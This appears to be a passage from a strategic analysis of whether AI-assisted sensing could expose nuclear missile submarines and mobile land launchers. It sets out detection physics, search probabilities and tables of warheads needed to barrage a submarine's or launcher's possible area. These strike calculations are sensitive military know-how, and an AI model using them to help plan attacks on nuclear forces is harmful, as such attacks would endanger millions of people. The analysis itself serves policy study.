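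Chinese naval researchers have estimated how far away American sonar arrays could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. In the figures that Stefanick reproduces, an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large array on the seabed would detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres. A fast submarine would be detectable at up to 49 kilometres by the towed array and up to 90 kilometres by the seabed array. A missile submarine on patrol has little reason to travel fast, so the figures for slow submarines are usually the relevant ones.

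### False alarms

Detecting submarines also requires not mistaking other things for them. Stefanick puts Russia's likely patrol areas at roughly 3 million square kilometres. Suppose a navy divides that area into 100,000 search cells, each about 5.5 kilometres across, and its detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 looks. Each sweep would then produce about 100 false contacts. If five submarines were at sea and the detector had a 90 percent chance of catching each one, the sweep would also yield four or five real contacts. Any one contact would have about a 4 percent chance of being a submarine.

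The navy could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter detection threshold. If the noise were purely random, cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about one false contact per sweep. With the same equipment, the chance of detecting each submarine would fall from 90 percent to about 54 percent, but an extra decibel or two of signal would restore it. Checking each contact a second time would also help, because random noise seldom produces another alarm in the same place.

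Many false contacts come from real sources, such as fishing boats, whales or decoys. Their sounds will still be there on the next look, and a stricter threshold won't remove them. AI is good at telling kinds of sound apart, so it could help more here than with random noise. But the hiding side can make the task harder. Stefanick points out that a decoy need only play a recording of a real submarine on a loop, and that sounds crossing shallow water lose the high frequencies that would help a listener tell the decoy from the submarine.

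### Passive sonar with AI

A sonar system turns the sound its microphones record into a chart of frequencies over time, on which rotating machinery appears as faint steady lines. Engineers can train a neural network on recordings of known vessels to detect these lines and recognise the pattern of a particular class of vessel. They can also train it on the usual sounds of one stretch of sea so that it flags unusual ones.

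Stefanick interprets the published research as showing that these networks work best when combined with models of ocean physics and conventional signal processing. With enough training data, they can outperform older classifiers at particular tasks. But their performance still degrades as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and no comprehensive analysis shows how well they perform as conditions vary by place and season. Conditions also change over the longer term. *Climate change and military power* (2024) examines how warming alters the way sound travels underwater and how this affects finding submarines. A network trained on old recordings might therefore need retraining.

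The US Navy tested an AI sonar for targeting submarines during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, in the summer of 2026, as Peck reported in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026). Lockheed Martin demonstrated the system with the navy, and Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes it as rapidly retrainable. Rapid retraining should help with changing conditions, but it doesn't solve the shortage of recordings of a rival's newest missile submarines, which the rival tries hard to keep anyone from recording.

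Software can also analyze longer recordings. Ten times as much recording time gains up to 10 decibels if the signal stays perfectly steady, and about 5 if the software can only average the signal's power. The benefit runs out because the submarine moves and the water between it and the microphones keeps shifting. Sensors could also be placed in more locations. Asia Times describes distributed acoustic sensing, which could turn ordinary undersea communication cables into sensors along their existing routes, but each stretch of cable would still have to pick up the submarine above the noise.

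### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine if the hull reflects enough sound. The sound weakens on the way to the submarine and again on the way back. If it spreads in all directions, doubling the range adds 12 decibels of loss, compared with 6 for one-way travel. Echoes from the seabed, the surface and schools of fish add clutter.

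Stefanick gives typical ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a 10-kilohertz sonar in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the depth. Lower frequencies carry further but require large, powerful transmitters. Designers can also coat a submarine's hull with material that absorbs the sonar pulses.

Active sonar also gives submarines time to leave, because they can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect them. A navy can partly solve this problem by separating the transmitter from many silent receivers, so that the submarine cannot tell where the receivers are. Such a network suits a state defending its own waters, where it can lay cables and doesn't mind being heard, but an intruder using active sonar inside a rival's bastion would reveal its presence.

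### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft have long carried magnetometers to detect this distortion, and Stefanick puts their range at about one kilometre. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range requires an instrument eight times as sensitive.

Quantum magnetometers use the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits to measure extremely weak magnetic fields. The review *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) cites researchers who expect one type to detect a submarine from 6 kilometres away. Asia Times suggests that tens of kilometres may be possible in theory. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, an instrument would have to be 216 times as sensitive to detect it at 6 kilometres as at one kilometre, and 27,000 times as sensitive at 30 kilometres.

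Even a perfect magnetometer would have to separate the submarine from everything else that disturbs the magnetic field, including magnetic storms, rocks and the motion of salty water in the swell. A more sensitive instrument also picks up these disturbances more strongly. Sanchez rejected quantum sensors for a similar reason in a seminar on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, because they do not address what currently limits detection. Sonar also has a longer range, according to the 2021 review, which cites an assessment that quantum technology will have little impact on missile submarines. Magnetometers could still help confirm a contact that sonar has already found.

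A submarine's other fields are even weaker. Studies that Stefanick cites suggest that its electric field stands out from natural noise only within tens of metres, and he sees no distinct advantage in measuring its gravity.

### Radar and the surface wake

Radar can measure the sea surface very finely, though it cannot penetrate the water. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a detailed image, and it works at night and through cloud. A moving submarine leaves turbulence, slow waves between layers of water of different density, and small changes in temperature. Some of these can reach the surface and alter its ripples.

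The difficulty in detecting a submerged submarine by satellite radar is the weakness of the signal, not the range, since satellites already image the sea from hundreds of kilometres up. The waves that the hull pushes up directly weaken with depth roughly as e^(−*gz*/*U*²), where *z* is the submarine's depth, *U* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 20 knots, the longest of these waves keep about one ten-thousandth of their strength. At 5 knots, nothing measurable is left. Radar would therefore have to rely on the turbulence and deeper waves that the submarine creates, which are harder to predict.

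Soviet and American scientists worked on detecting submarine wakes with radar from the 1970s. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which radar can identify a wake in suitable conditions. The chance of detection drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, the wind is strong, or the radar is far away relative to its speed. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellite radar could detect slow, deep missile submarines with high probability and few false alarms. It might work better against attack submarines moving fast through shallow water, which would help a country protect its missile submarines.

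### Lidar

Lidar is the optical counterpart of radar. It fires a short laser pulse into the sea and times the light that comes back from the water, the seabed or a hull. A 2019 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives 200 metres as the present depth limit and mentions projections of 500 metres, based on a Chinese satellite project called Guanlan.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect a submarine 500 metres down with pulses of light. Stefanick cites a model in which a 5-joule pulse comes close to the limit for eye safety. A pulse of green light with that energy contains about 10¹⁹ photons. If the water removes 5 percent of the light per metre, fewer than one photon would return for every hundred pulses, even if the hull were a perfect mirror and a telescope caught all the returning light. More photons would return through the clearest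 water, but a telescope in orbit would collect only a minute fraction of them.

Lidar also has trouble covering enough ocean. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometres per second, so Stefanick estimates that its laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second, with an average power of some 2 kilowatts, to put three pulses on a hull ten metres wide. Clouds block the light, and they cover between half and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Lidar is more practical on aircraft, which fly closer to the water, but each aircraft covers a narrow strip and has to fly where the rival might shoot it down.

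### Why the main studies disagree

Sanchez asked what limits each proposed technology today and made order-of-magnitude estimates of what each could add. He concluded that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the present limits, and that space-based sensors and lidar would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. For AI applied to passive sonar, the results in the unclassified literature pointed to gradual improvement. He therefore thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

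Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of policy news, they criticize the idea of an AI "kill web", a network that links many sensors and weapons. They argue that underwater physics sharply limits such networks, so stealth will matter more than connectivity.

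Bradbury and colleagues relied on expert judgement. At a workshop in Canberra in May 2019, specialists in fields from marine science to nuclear physics listed ten issues that would affect detection, such as batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and the submarines' own countermeasures. They gave each issue two possible outcomes, each with a starting probability of 50 percent. They then judged how strongly one outcome would bring about another, mostly at 75 or 90 percent, and added opinions from 16 publications. Intelfuze, software designed for intelligence analysts, combined all this into a probability.

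The result was 80 percent. It rose to 88 percent if the submarines' countermeasures did not improve, and fell to 71 percent if the searcher lacked favourable geography. Under both conditions, it was 83 percent. The paper inferred that countermeasures would matter much less than they had in the Cold War, when Western submarines became quieter by orders of magnitude.

These percentages are not based on any measured range, noise level or signal strength. One 2015 report on undersea warfare by the analyst Bryan Clark supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues and was the only source on batteries. One of the papers supporting the 90 percent rating for new sensors was about detecting sharks from traces of DNA in seawater. The small effect of countermeasures follows largely from the inputs, because the workshop weighted countermeasures at 75 percent and two opposing influences at 90 percent each.

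The model's result also depends heavily on treating advances in different fields as separate contributions to ocean transparency instead of joint requirements. A working network would need adequate sensors, vehicles, batteries and communications all at once. If each had an independent 75 percent chance of arriving, the chance of getting all four would be 32 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 66 percent. Progress in one field probably goes with progress in others, which would raise these figures. Williams, who co-wrote the study, calls the model inherently subjective in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) and expects new evidence to change it.

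The two sides also define success differently. Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can measure it finely enough to detect large foreign objects such as submarines. Sanchez asks whether an attacker could threaten the whole submarine force with a disarming strike, which is much harder than detecting submarines. Bradbury's team deliberately allowed for discoveries that nobody can yet describe, while Sanchez assessed technologies already proposed.

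Sanchez's approach is better for assessing any specific sensor. The Australian approach allows for surprises, which superhuman AI would make more likely, but that allowance is hard to test. *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, an article in The Strategist, recalls earlier bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s and calls the worry partly unfalsifiable.

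### China's seabed-to-space programme

China has the most ambitious published plan for monitoring the sea. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe the five layers of its Transparent Ocean strategy: satellites, surface platforms, instruments in the water column, seabed cables and sensors, and AI software called the "Deep Blue Brain" that merges the data. In drills near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracks and ocean data in real time. Graham and Singer treat the exercise as an early demonstration of an automated network that China plans to extend across several seas.

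There is better evidence for parts of the system than for the whole. Stefanick cites reports that China completed a shore-based fibre-optic listening array in 2010, and that in 2017 it announced more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, for a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Guanlan, the satellite project behind the 500-metre projection for lidar, is officially an ocean science mission. Its designers spoke of a transparent ocean only down to around the thermocline, where the water cools quickly with depth. The drills that state media describe were with a friendly navy, so they show little about how hard it would be to find an American missile submarine that is trying to hide.

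Horowitz (2026), who directs Perry World House, told a US congressional commission in February that China is partway through what may be the most important build-up of undersea military power since the Cold War. He said it is meant to undermine American superiority under the sea. China's undersea sensor network is still far from mature. The sensors already in place cover waters close to China, where they can warn of American attack submarines and so help protect China's own missile submarines. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to use and do not need to enter those waters.

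### Which limits would bind any AI

No software can change how quickly seawater absorbs light and radar, how steeply a magnetic field falls with distance, or how fast sound travels through water, which is about 1,500 metres per second. At that speed, a sensor's acoustic message takes 100 seconds to reach a station 150 kilometres away, and sound can carry very little data. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Jones says that basic physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with an underwater drone. Cables are much faster, but they tie the sensors to one place and an enemy can cut them.

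There is also a best possible detector for any given mixture of signal and noise, and a more intelligent designer cannot beat it. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, software that joins contacts into tracks can fail even with unlimited computing power. It is unclear how far today's naval software falls short of the best possible. Perfect processing would multiply detection range by 1.4 to 2 if the shortfall is 3 decibels, and by 3 to 10 if it is 10 decibels.

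The remaining obstacles are limited data, computing and money, and superhuman AI could ease all three. It could build better models of how sound moves through a particular sea, simulate submarines it had few recordings of, and sort contacts faster than any human staff. It could also make sensors cheaper, which may matter most. A listening post with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching 3 million square kilometres at once would take about 38,000 posts. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, they would cost $3.8 billion, less than one new American missile submarine. Doubling the range would cut the number to about 9,500.

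Physics does not rule out covering a limited sea with many short-range sensors. But the calculation omits power, communications and replacements, and it assumes that the rival would leave thousands of foreign devices undisturbed in waters it patrols. Covering the American patrol areas would take roughly ten times as many sensors. The defender can use the same advances more easily because it can collect data in its own waters continuously and connect its sensors to the shore.

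Unclassified studies can establish most of these physical limits but not how close any navy has come to them, because the noise of particular submarines, the performance of the best arrays and the quality of the software are secret. In a chart published in 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's main class of missile submarine as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources claimed that the same class was about as quiet as an American Los Angeles-class attack submarine. An error of 10 decibels in such an estimate could change the calculated detection range by a factor of three or more.

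A navy that could detect its rival's submarines would have good reason to hide the fact, as the United States did in the Cold War. Government spending offers indirect evidence. The United States, Russia and China all have access to secret research and are still investing in new missile submarines, which suggests that none of them expects submarines to become easy to detect soon. However, these programmes also reflect decades-old decisions that are costly to reverse.

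## Tracking and destroying a whole submarine fleet at once

A detection gives an attacker one submarine's location at one moment. A disarming strike requires the location of every missile submarine at sea, kept current until the weapons arrive. Garwin (1972), in *Antisubmarine warfare and national security*, divided the hunt into intelligence, detection, localization and destruction.

After detecting a possible target, the attacker has to determine whether it is a missile submarine rather than an attack submarine, a whale or a decoy. It then has to narrow down the position. At their peak, American seabed arrays could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a cooperation body for European armies. The attacker must then track the submarine for days or weeks while bringing a weapon within range.

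The strikes also have to be nearly simultaneous. An underwater explosion can be heard across an ocean basin, so a torpedo fired an hour early might alert the victim before any missile had reached its silos. But radio barely reaches submarines at depth, and a hunter that has just lost its target cannot easily report this without risking detection. The attacker might therefore have to set a time in advance and trust that every hunter would still be in position. Afterwards it would have to find out whether each submarine had sunk, which would be hard because a missile submarine that escaped would be about as quiet as a wreck.

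### A contact lost for a day

If an attacker loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9.3 kilometres an hour), a day later it could be anywhere within about 222 kilometres of its last known position, an area of roughly 155,000 square kilometres. The submarine would reach the edge of that circle only by holding a straight course, and coasts or shallow water may rule out part of the area. It could travel farther by going faster, but it would make more noise.

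A hunter that starts searching a day late has little chance. If the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the growing circle, the chance of ever finding it is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*wu*/(π*v*²*t*)),

where *w* is the width of the strip the hunter can search, *u* is the hunter's speed, *v* is the submarine's speed and *t* is the delay before the search begins. An attack submarine that detects everything within 10 kilometres and searches at 10 kilometres an hour covers 200 square kilometres an hour. If it starts after 24 hours, its chance is about 3 percent, and ten such hunters together have a 27 percent chance. If they start after six hours, the figures are 12 and 71 percent. Aircraft can search faster, but only where the defender cannot shoot them down.

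The attacker might instead try to blanket the area with nuclear warheads. Pimpale states that a one-megaton depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres). The table uses that radius for a submarine moving at 5 knots and includes the overlap between blasts needed to leave no gaps.

| Time since the last exact position | Farthest possible distance | Area | One-megaton warheads to cover it |
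|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 km² | 4 |
| 1 hour | 9.3 km | 270 km² | about 11 |
| 6 hours | 56 km | 9,700 km² | about 300 |
| 24 hours | 222 km | 155,000 km² | about 4,600 |

After a day, destroying one submarine would take more warheads than Russia has in its whole stockpile. Most modern warheads are well below a megaton. Lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so an attacker using 100-kiloton warheads would need nearly five times as many as one using one-megaton warheads.

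The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble?* (2019) presents the opposing claim that missiles could barrage submarine patrol areas. An article from the Naval Submarine League warns that a nuclear weapon's lethal radius may not make up for an imprecise estimate of the target's position. The arithmetic supports this, since destroying one submarine would take about 900 one-megaton warheads if it were located no more precisely than the old seabed arrays allowed.

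A single one-megaton warhead would probably be enough to destroy a submarine if the attacker knew its exact position at launch and the missile arrived within 20 minutes. A submarine at 5 knots needs 23 minutes to travel 3.6 kilometres. An attacker that tracked the submarines continuously could therefore destroy them with missiles, without keeping a hunter near each one.

### A search of a bastion

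Stefanick divides the hunt into search and detection, localization, identification and tracking, and argues that the defender can add uncertainty at every stage. His main example is an American search for five Russian or five Chinese missile submarines in about 3 million square kilometres of sea. He makes the task unrealistically easy by assuming that ten attack submarines detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, face no interference and know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is patrolling.

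If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five within 63 days. But a moving boat may enter water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it rises more and more slowly and never reaches 100 percent. Stefanick calculates that after about 180 days the hunters would have a 95 percent chance of finding any given boat and a 77 percent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, they would have only about a 10 percent chance of having found all five, and a 28 percent chance of having found just one or two. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because the hunters would also have to keep tracking the first submarine while they looked for the last.

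Search time is inversely proportional to the number of hunters, their speed and their detection range. Doubling the range would cut the search from 180 days to 90. Finishing in one day would take 1,800 attack submarines. The United States had 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war over Taiwan it would need many of them to sink Chinese ships and protect its own.

### Following submarines from port

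An attacker can avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it leaves port. Stefanick and Pimpale both quote Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, as saying that the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. This is the most direct public testimony that a navy has tracked a whole fleet at once, although it is one officer's recollection and probably covers only the Pacific. Nautilus Institute's *off the beach underwater warfare in the 21st century* describes the scale of the effort, with hundreds of surface warships and patrol aircraft supporting the trailing submarines.

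This would be harder to repeat today. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance, so the follower has to keep changing course to work out how far away its target is. To do that, it must be able to move faster than the target while staying quiet. American submarines could do this against Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis began. He concluded that the navy had to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

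In theory, an attacker could track each submarine by attaching a hidden tag to its hull. The tag would have to send a signal strong enough for the attacker to receive, and the defender could then detect that signal too. Navies can also inspect hulls in port with underwater robots.

### Open oceans and defended bastions

The United States protects its missile submarines by making them impractical to search for. The submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific for an average of 77 days, largely without help from other ships. Stefanick estimates that searching their patrol areas would take about ten times as long as searching a Russian or Chinese bastion. Under the assumptions in his example, ten attack submarines would need about five years to have a 95 percent chance of finding each missile submarine.

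Russian and Chinese submarines are quieter than they used to be, but the United States can still detect them more easily than Russia and China can detect American ones, and its allies watch the routes to the open ocean. Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home, called bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is thought to use the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea. Air defences, ships, attack submarines and seabed sensors make these waters dangerous for intruders but cannot keep every intruder out. The edge of the Barents and Kara bastion that faces the Arctic Ocean is about 2,400 kilometres long.

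While an attack submarine searches a bastion, the defender searches for the submarine. If the defender finds intruders at an average rate *a*, and an intruder finds missile submarines at an average rate *b*, the defender's chance of finding the intruder first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In Stefanick's example, a lone hunter would need an average of 125 days to find the boat in its part of the bastion. If the defender's sensors would take an average of 30 days to detect the hunter, the defender has about an 80 percent chance of finding it first.

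An attack submarine that has found its target is still at risk, because the missile submarine can lead any follower through a field of friendly sensors. Cold War analysts called this delousing, and it works even if the missile submarine's crew do not know they are being followed.

Stefanick argues from these advantages that new sensors and drones will protect home waters before they threaten distant fleets. A defender can also recharge its drones close to where they patrol. Russia has reportedly placed part of one seabed sonar system 160 kilometres from the coast and planned at least four such systems. Asia Times expects China's growing network to force the United States and its allies to develop ways to counter sensors and underwater drones.

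Stefanick assumes that the two sides' technology will improve roughly in parallel. Pimpale replies that AI-assisted research could put one side many years ahead. With such a lead, an attacker might build drones too quiet for the defender's sensors to detect. The attacker would still have to operate them far from home, in waters the defender patrols.

### Underwater drones as trackers

Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, advises the US military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. A small, slow drone is hard for a submarine to hear, and searching for it with active sonar would reveal the submarine's own position. Drones are also cheaper than crewed vessels and quicker to improve. Pimpale expects a new type of submarine to take at least five to seven years even if AI does most of the design work, while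 engineers could build and test new drones much faster.

The first difficulty is endurance. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy, whom Stefanick cites, calculated that a large drone with a new hydrogen-oxygen power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, which would take 12 days, but only 560 kilometres at 10 knots, which would take 29 hours. Following an American submarine through an average patrol would therefore take at least seven drones in turn. The submarine could also exhaust the drone following it by doubling its speed to 10 knots for little more than a day, although it would make more noise. A small nuclear reactor would remove this limit, but Stefanick thinks a reactor-powered drone would need so much quieting that it would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

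Communication has a larger effect on the number of drones. A drone running low on power has to call a replacement, and a sound loud enough to carry far would also alert the submarine. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous. Nobody knows in advance where the submarine will go, so replacements would have to wait at 10-kilometre intervals across the whole patrol area. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair, which Stefanick calls impractical.

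Cheap automated production would weaken that objection. A fleet of 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion at a hypothetical price of $1 million each, but only $10 billion at $100,000 each, which a large military budget could cover over several years.

The number also depends heavily on how the drones communicate. If a drone could release a small buoy that radioed its position to a satellite, the replacements could wait 100 kilometres apart, and about 1,000 would cover the same area. The nearest one would be at most about 70 kilometres away and, travelling at 10 knots, could catch a 5-knot submarine in about seven hours. But the drone would be noisier at that speed, and the defender might intercept the radio signal. Baker describes real-time data transmission from deep water as a distant aspiration.

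Drones could also search a bastion. To match Stefanick's 180-day search in a single day, an attacker would need about 1,800 vehicles as capable as an attack submarine. If each drone had half the detection range and half the speed, the attacker would need about 7,200, costing $7.2 billion at $1 million each. At that price, the main obstacles would be getting thousands of drones into a defended sea without the defender noticing and receiving their reports.

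The defender could build drones in the same way and would get more use out of each, because they would travel less far to reach their patrol areas. A drone with a range of 2,780 kilometres that is based 1,000 kilometres away has 780 kilometres left for patrolling after the journey there and back. If it is based 200 kilometres away, it has 2,380 kilometres left, about three times as much.

### Decoys, jamming and escorts

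Decoys make it harder to classify a contact. Russia's Rubin design bureau has presented Surrogat, a large underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Its advertised range is about 1,400 kilometres. Stefanick notes that nobody can independently confirm whether the drone is in service. An attacker must either track and strike a convincing decoy as well or spend time checking it.

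If a hunter meets *f* false contacts per hour of searching and needs *h* hours to check each one, the search takes about 1 + *fh* times as long as it would with none. With one false contact every four hours of searching and six hours to check each, Stefanick's 180-day search would take 450 days.

A defender can also disrupt the attacker's sensors and the links between them by broadcasting noise underwater, jamming radar satellites or cutting cables. In 2021 someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network. A network spread across an ocean is particularly exposed because the attacker cannot guard all of it. If the attacker lost track of a submarine for a few hours, it would have to search a very large area to find it again.

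Ships, aircraft and attack submarines can escort missile submarines out of port and check whether they are being followed. Mines controlled from the shore can protect the approaches to a base, although each mine endangers a submarine only within some tens of metres. A ship guarding a bastion cannot fight elsewhere. Escorts also put conventional forces close to nuclear ones. An American submarine hunting Chinese attack submarines in a conventional war might come across a missile submarine by accident, and Chinese leaders could mistake the encounter for the start of a disarming strike.

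Pimpale argues that an attacker might not need to find every boat. It could rely on missile defence, block the order to fire, or use weapons in orbit to destroy a submarine minutes after its first launch, limiting it to one or two missiles. But two missiles from an American submarine would typically carry eight to ten warheads between them. The attacker would also have to put the weapons in orbit beforehand, and the rival might notice.

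### Small fleets and submarines in port

Britain and France may each have only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker could concentrate all its hunters on that boat and would need to succeed only once. In Stefanick's example, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding any one submarine had only a 77 percent chance of finding all five in a group. This matters most for Britain, which has no other nuclear forces.

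Finding a single boat in the open ocean would still be very hard. If a British submarine had 10 million square kilometres to patrol, ten attack submarines with the abilities that Stefanick assumes would need about 620 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding it, more than three times the length of Britain's longest recent patrols. The greater danger is that a rival follows the submarine from its base. British missile submarines all leave from Faslane in Scotland, and French ones from Île Longue near Brest, so a rival knows where to wait. A single undetected follower could threaten every British nuclear weapon at sea. An attacker would also have to consider the United States, which has promised to defend both countries through NATO, so their fleets' exposure would matter most if that promise were in doubt.

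Submarines in port are already exposed, because satellites can see them and missiles can reach them. All 14 American missile submarines operate from two bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Kitsap in Washington state. A few warheads could destroy every submarine at a base, though they might also kill many civilians. *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimated that an attack on a submarine support facility near Charleston, South Carolina, would put more than 200,000 people at risk. China hides some of its submarines in tunnels, but it is not publicly known how well the tunnels would withstand an attack.

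Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. A state that feared such an attack could send more submarines to sea, but those under repair could not leave, and the others would need time to reach safer waters. A Chinese submarine leaving Hainan must travel about 500 kilometres to reach the deeper parts of the South China Sea, which takes more than two days at 5 knots.

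## Finding mobile missile launchers on land

A mobile launcher in its garrison is as exposed as a submarine in port, because rivals know where the garrisons are. Pimpale notes that Russia and China both keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime. If the crews get warning and drive out, an attacker has to find each vehicle among the country's traffic, forests and tunnels.

### Garrisons and dispersal

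Dispersed crews can survive by driving continuously, so that warheads aimed at their last known position miss them, or by driving a short way unobserved and then hiding under trees, in a building or in a tunnel. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) estimated from photographs that China's DF-31 launcher weighs about 55.7 tonnes with its missile, just under the national limit of 56.1 tonnes for trucks on standard roads. Li inferred that China may have accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead so that the launcher could use those roads. In one exercise described by Chinese media, a crew fitted the warhead on the fifth day of a patrol, in bad weather, and simulated a launch on the eighth. In another, preparing to launch took about half an hour, and the vehicle presumably had to stand still for most of that time.

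CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to an American first strike on China. Very few of China's mobile intercontinental missiles survive a peacetime strike. More survive on high alert, but a strike in the 2030s might still reduce a considerably larger force to at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. The model assumes that crews would drive to prepared underground sites. Secret sites protect launchers well, but an attacker that has found them can treat them as fixed targets.

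Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and warns that doing so in a crisis could provoke an attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, add that an attacker whose satellites detected the preparations could feel it had to strike before the launchers left. Li proposed that China instead occasionally move a few launchers in peacetime, without warheads, and hide them somewhere new. If a tenth of its 130 or so intercontinental launchers were in places the attacker didn't know, about 13 would escape a surprise attack, although their warheads would also have to survive and reach them.

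### Cameras and radar in orbit

Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. They checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. The company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites pass over a target about six times a day, and it plans up to 30 daily passes. But more passes help only when the target is visible, and a launcher crew can wait for night or cloud before moving.

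Continuous tracking would therefore depend on radar, which works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar can show a parked vehicle. A second radar mode detects moving vehicles by the Doppler effect, the slight change in the frequency of an echo from something approaching or receding, so it misses vehicles that have stopped or are driving across the beam. Li assumed that a planned American system would detect vehicles approaching or receding at more than 2.4 kilometres an hour. At that threshold, a launcher driving at 20 kilometres an hour would go undetected on about 8 percent of possible headings, and one driving at 5 kilometres an hour on about a third.

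Buildings, hills and trees also block the radar's view. Li calculated that a row of three-storey buildings three metres from the launcher would hide it until the satellite was 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also fails when the satellite is above about 70 degrees and looking almost straight down, so it could see the launcher for only about a quarter of the satellite's pass. A road lined with trees might leave it almost no view. China can predict the satellites' orbits and choose its launchers' routes accordingly.

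Software then has to pick out the launchers, and false alarms are a problem on land as they are at sea. If a sweep covered 130 launchers and 300,000 large trucks, software that caught 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 trucks would produce about 117 real contacts and 300 false ones.

A second kind of sensor could remove most of the false contacts. Satellites that intercept radio signals can locate a transmitter by triangulation, and a radar can then check whether a heavy vehicle is there. If each sensor wrongly flags one truck in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same truck only about once in a million. Bracken expects the breakthrough to come from combining sources such as drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informers, with AI deciding where to look next.

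### The area a launcher can reach between looks

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and satellites detect it every half hour. Just before the next sighting, an attacker fires a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away, and it takes 14 minutes to arrive. By then, 44 minutes have passed since the last sighting, and the launcher could be anywhere within 29 kilometres of that position, an area of about 2,700 square kilometres.

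The attacker might need to cover only the roads in that area. The number of warheads is then

*n* = *ρ*π*R*²/(2*r*),

where *ρ* is the length of road per square kilometre, *R* is the farthest distance the launcher could have driven and *r* is the distance out to which a warhead would destroy it. Li used 2.9 kilometres for *r*, for a 100-kiloton warhead, and China's average of 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre. Where roads are dense, the attacker has to cover the whole area. Li calculated the case with no gap, and the other rows extend the same method.

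| Gap before the missile is fired | Farthest distance at 40 km/h | Area | Warheads, average roads | Warheads, dense roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 km | 270 km² | 8 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² | 24 | 49 |
| 30 minutes | 29 km | 2,700 km² | 80 | 160 |
| 4 hours | 169 km | 90,000 km² | 2,700 | 5,400 |

Roads wind, so the real distances would be shorter. The number of warheads needed also rises with the square of the launcher's speed, so a launcher limited to 20 kilometres an hour would take only a quarter as many.

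Li assumed that China would have 20 such launchers and concluded that the United States could destroy them all if it knew where they were when it fired. China now has about 130. If they were moving at 40 kilometres an hour, destroying them all would take between about 1,000 and 2,100 warheads, even if the United States fired the moment it located them. The United States has about 1,770 warheads deployed. A ten-minute delay between locating the launchers and firing would raise the lower figure to more than 3,000. CSIS adds that the United States would have to hold some weapons back to deter Russia.

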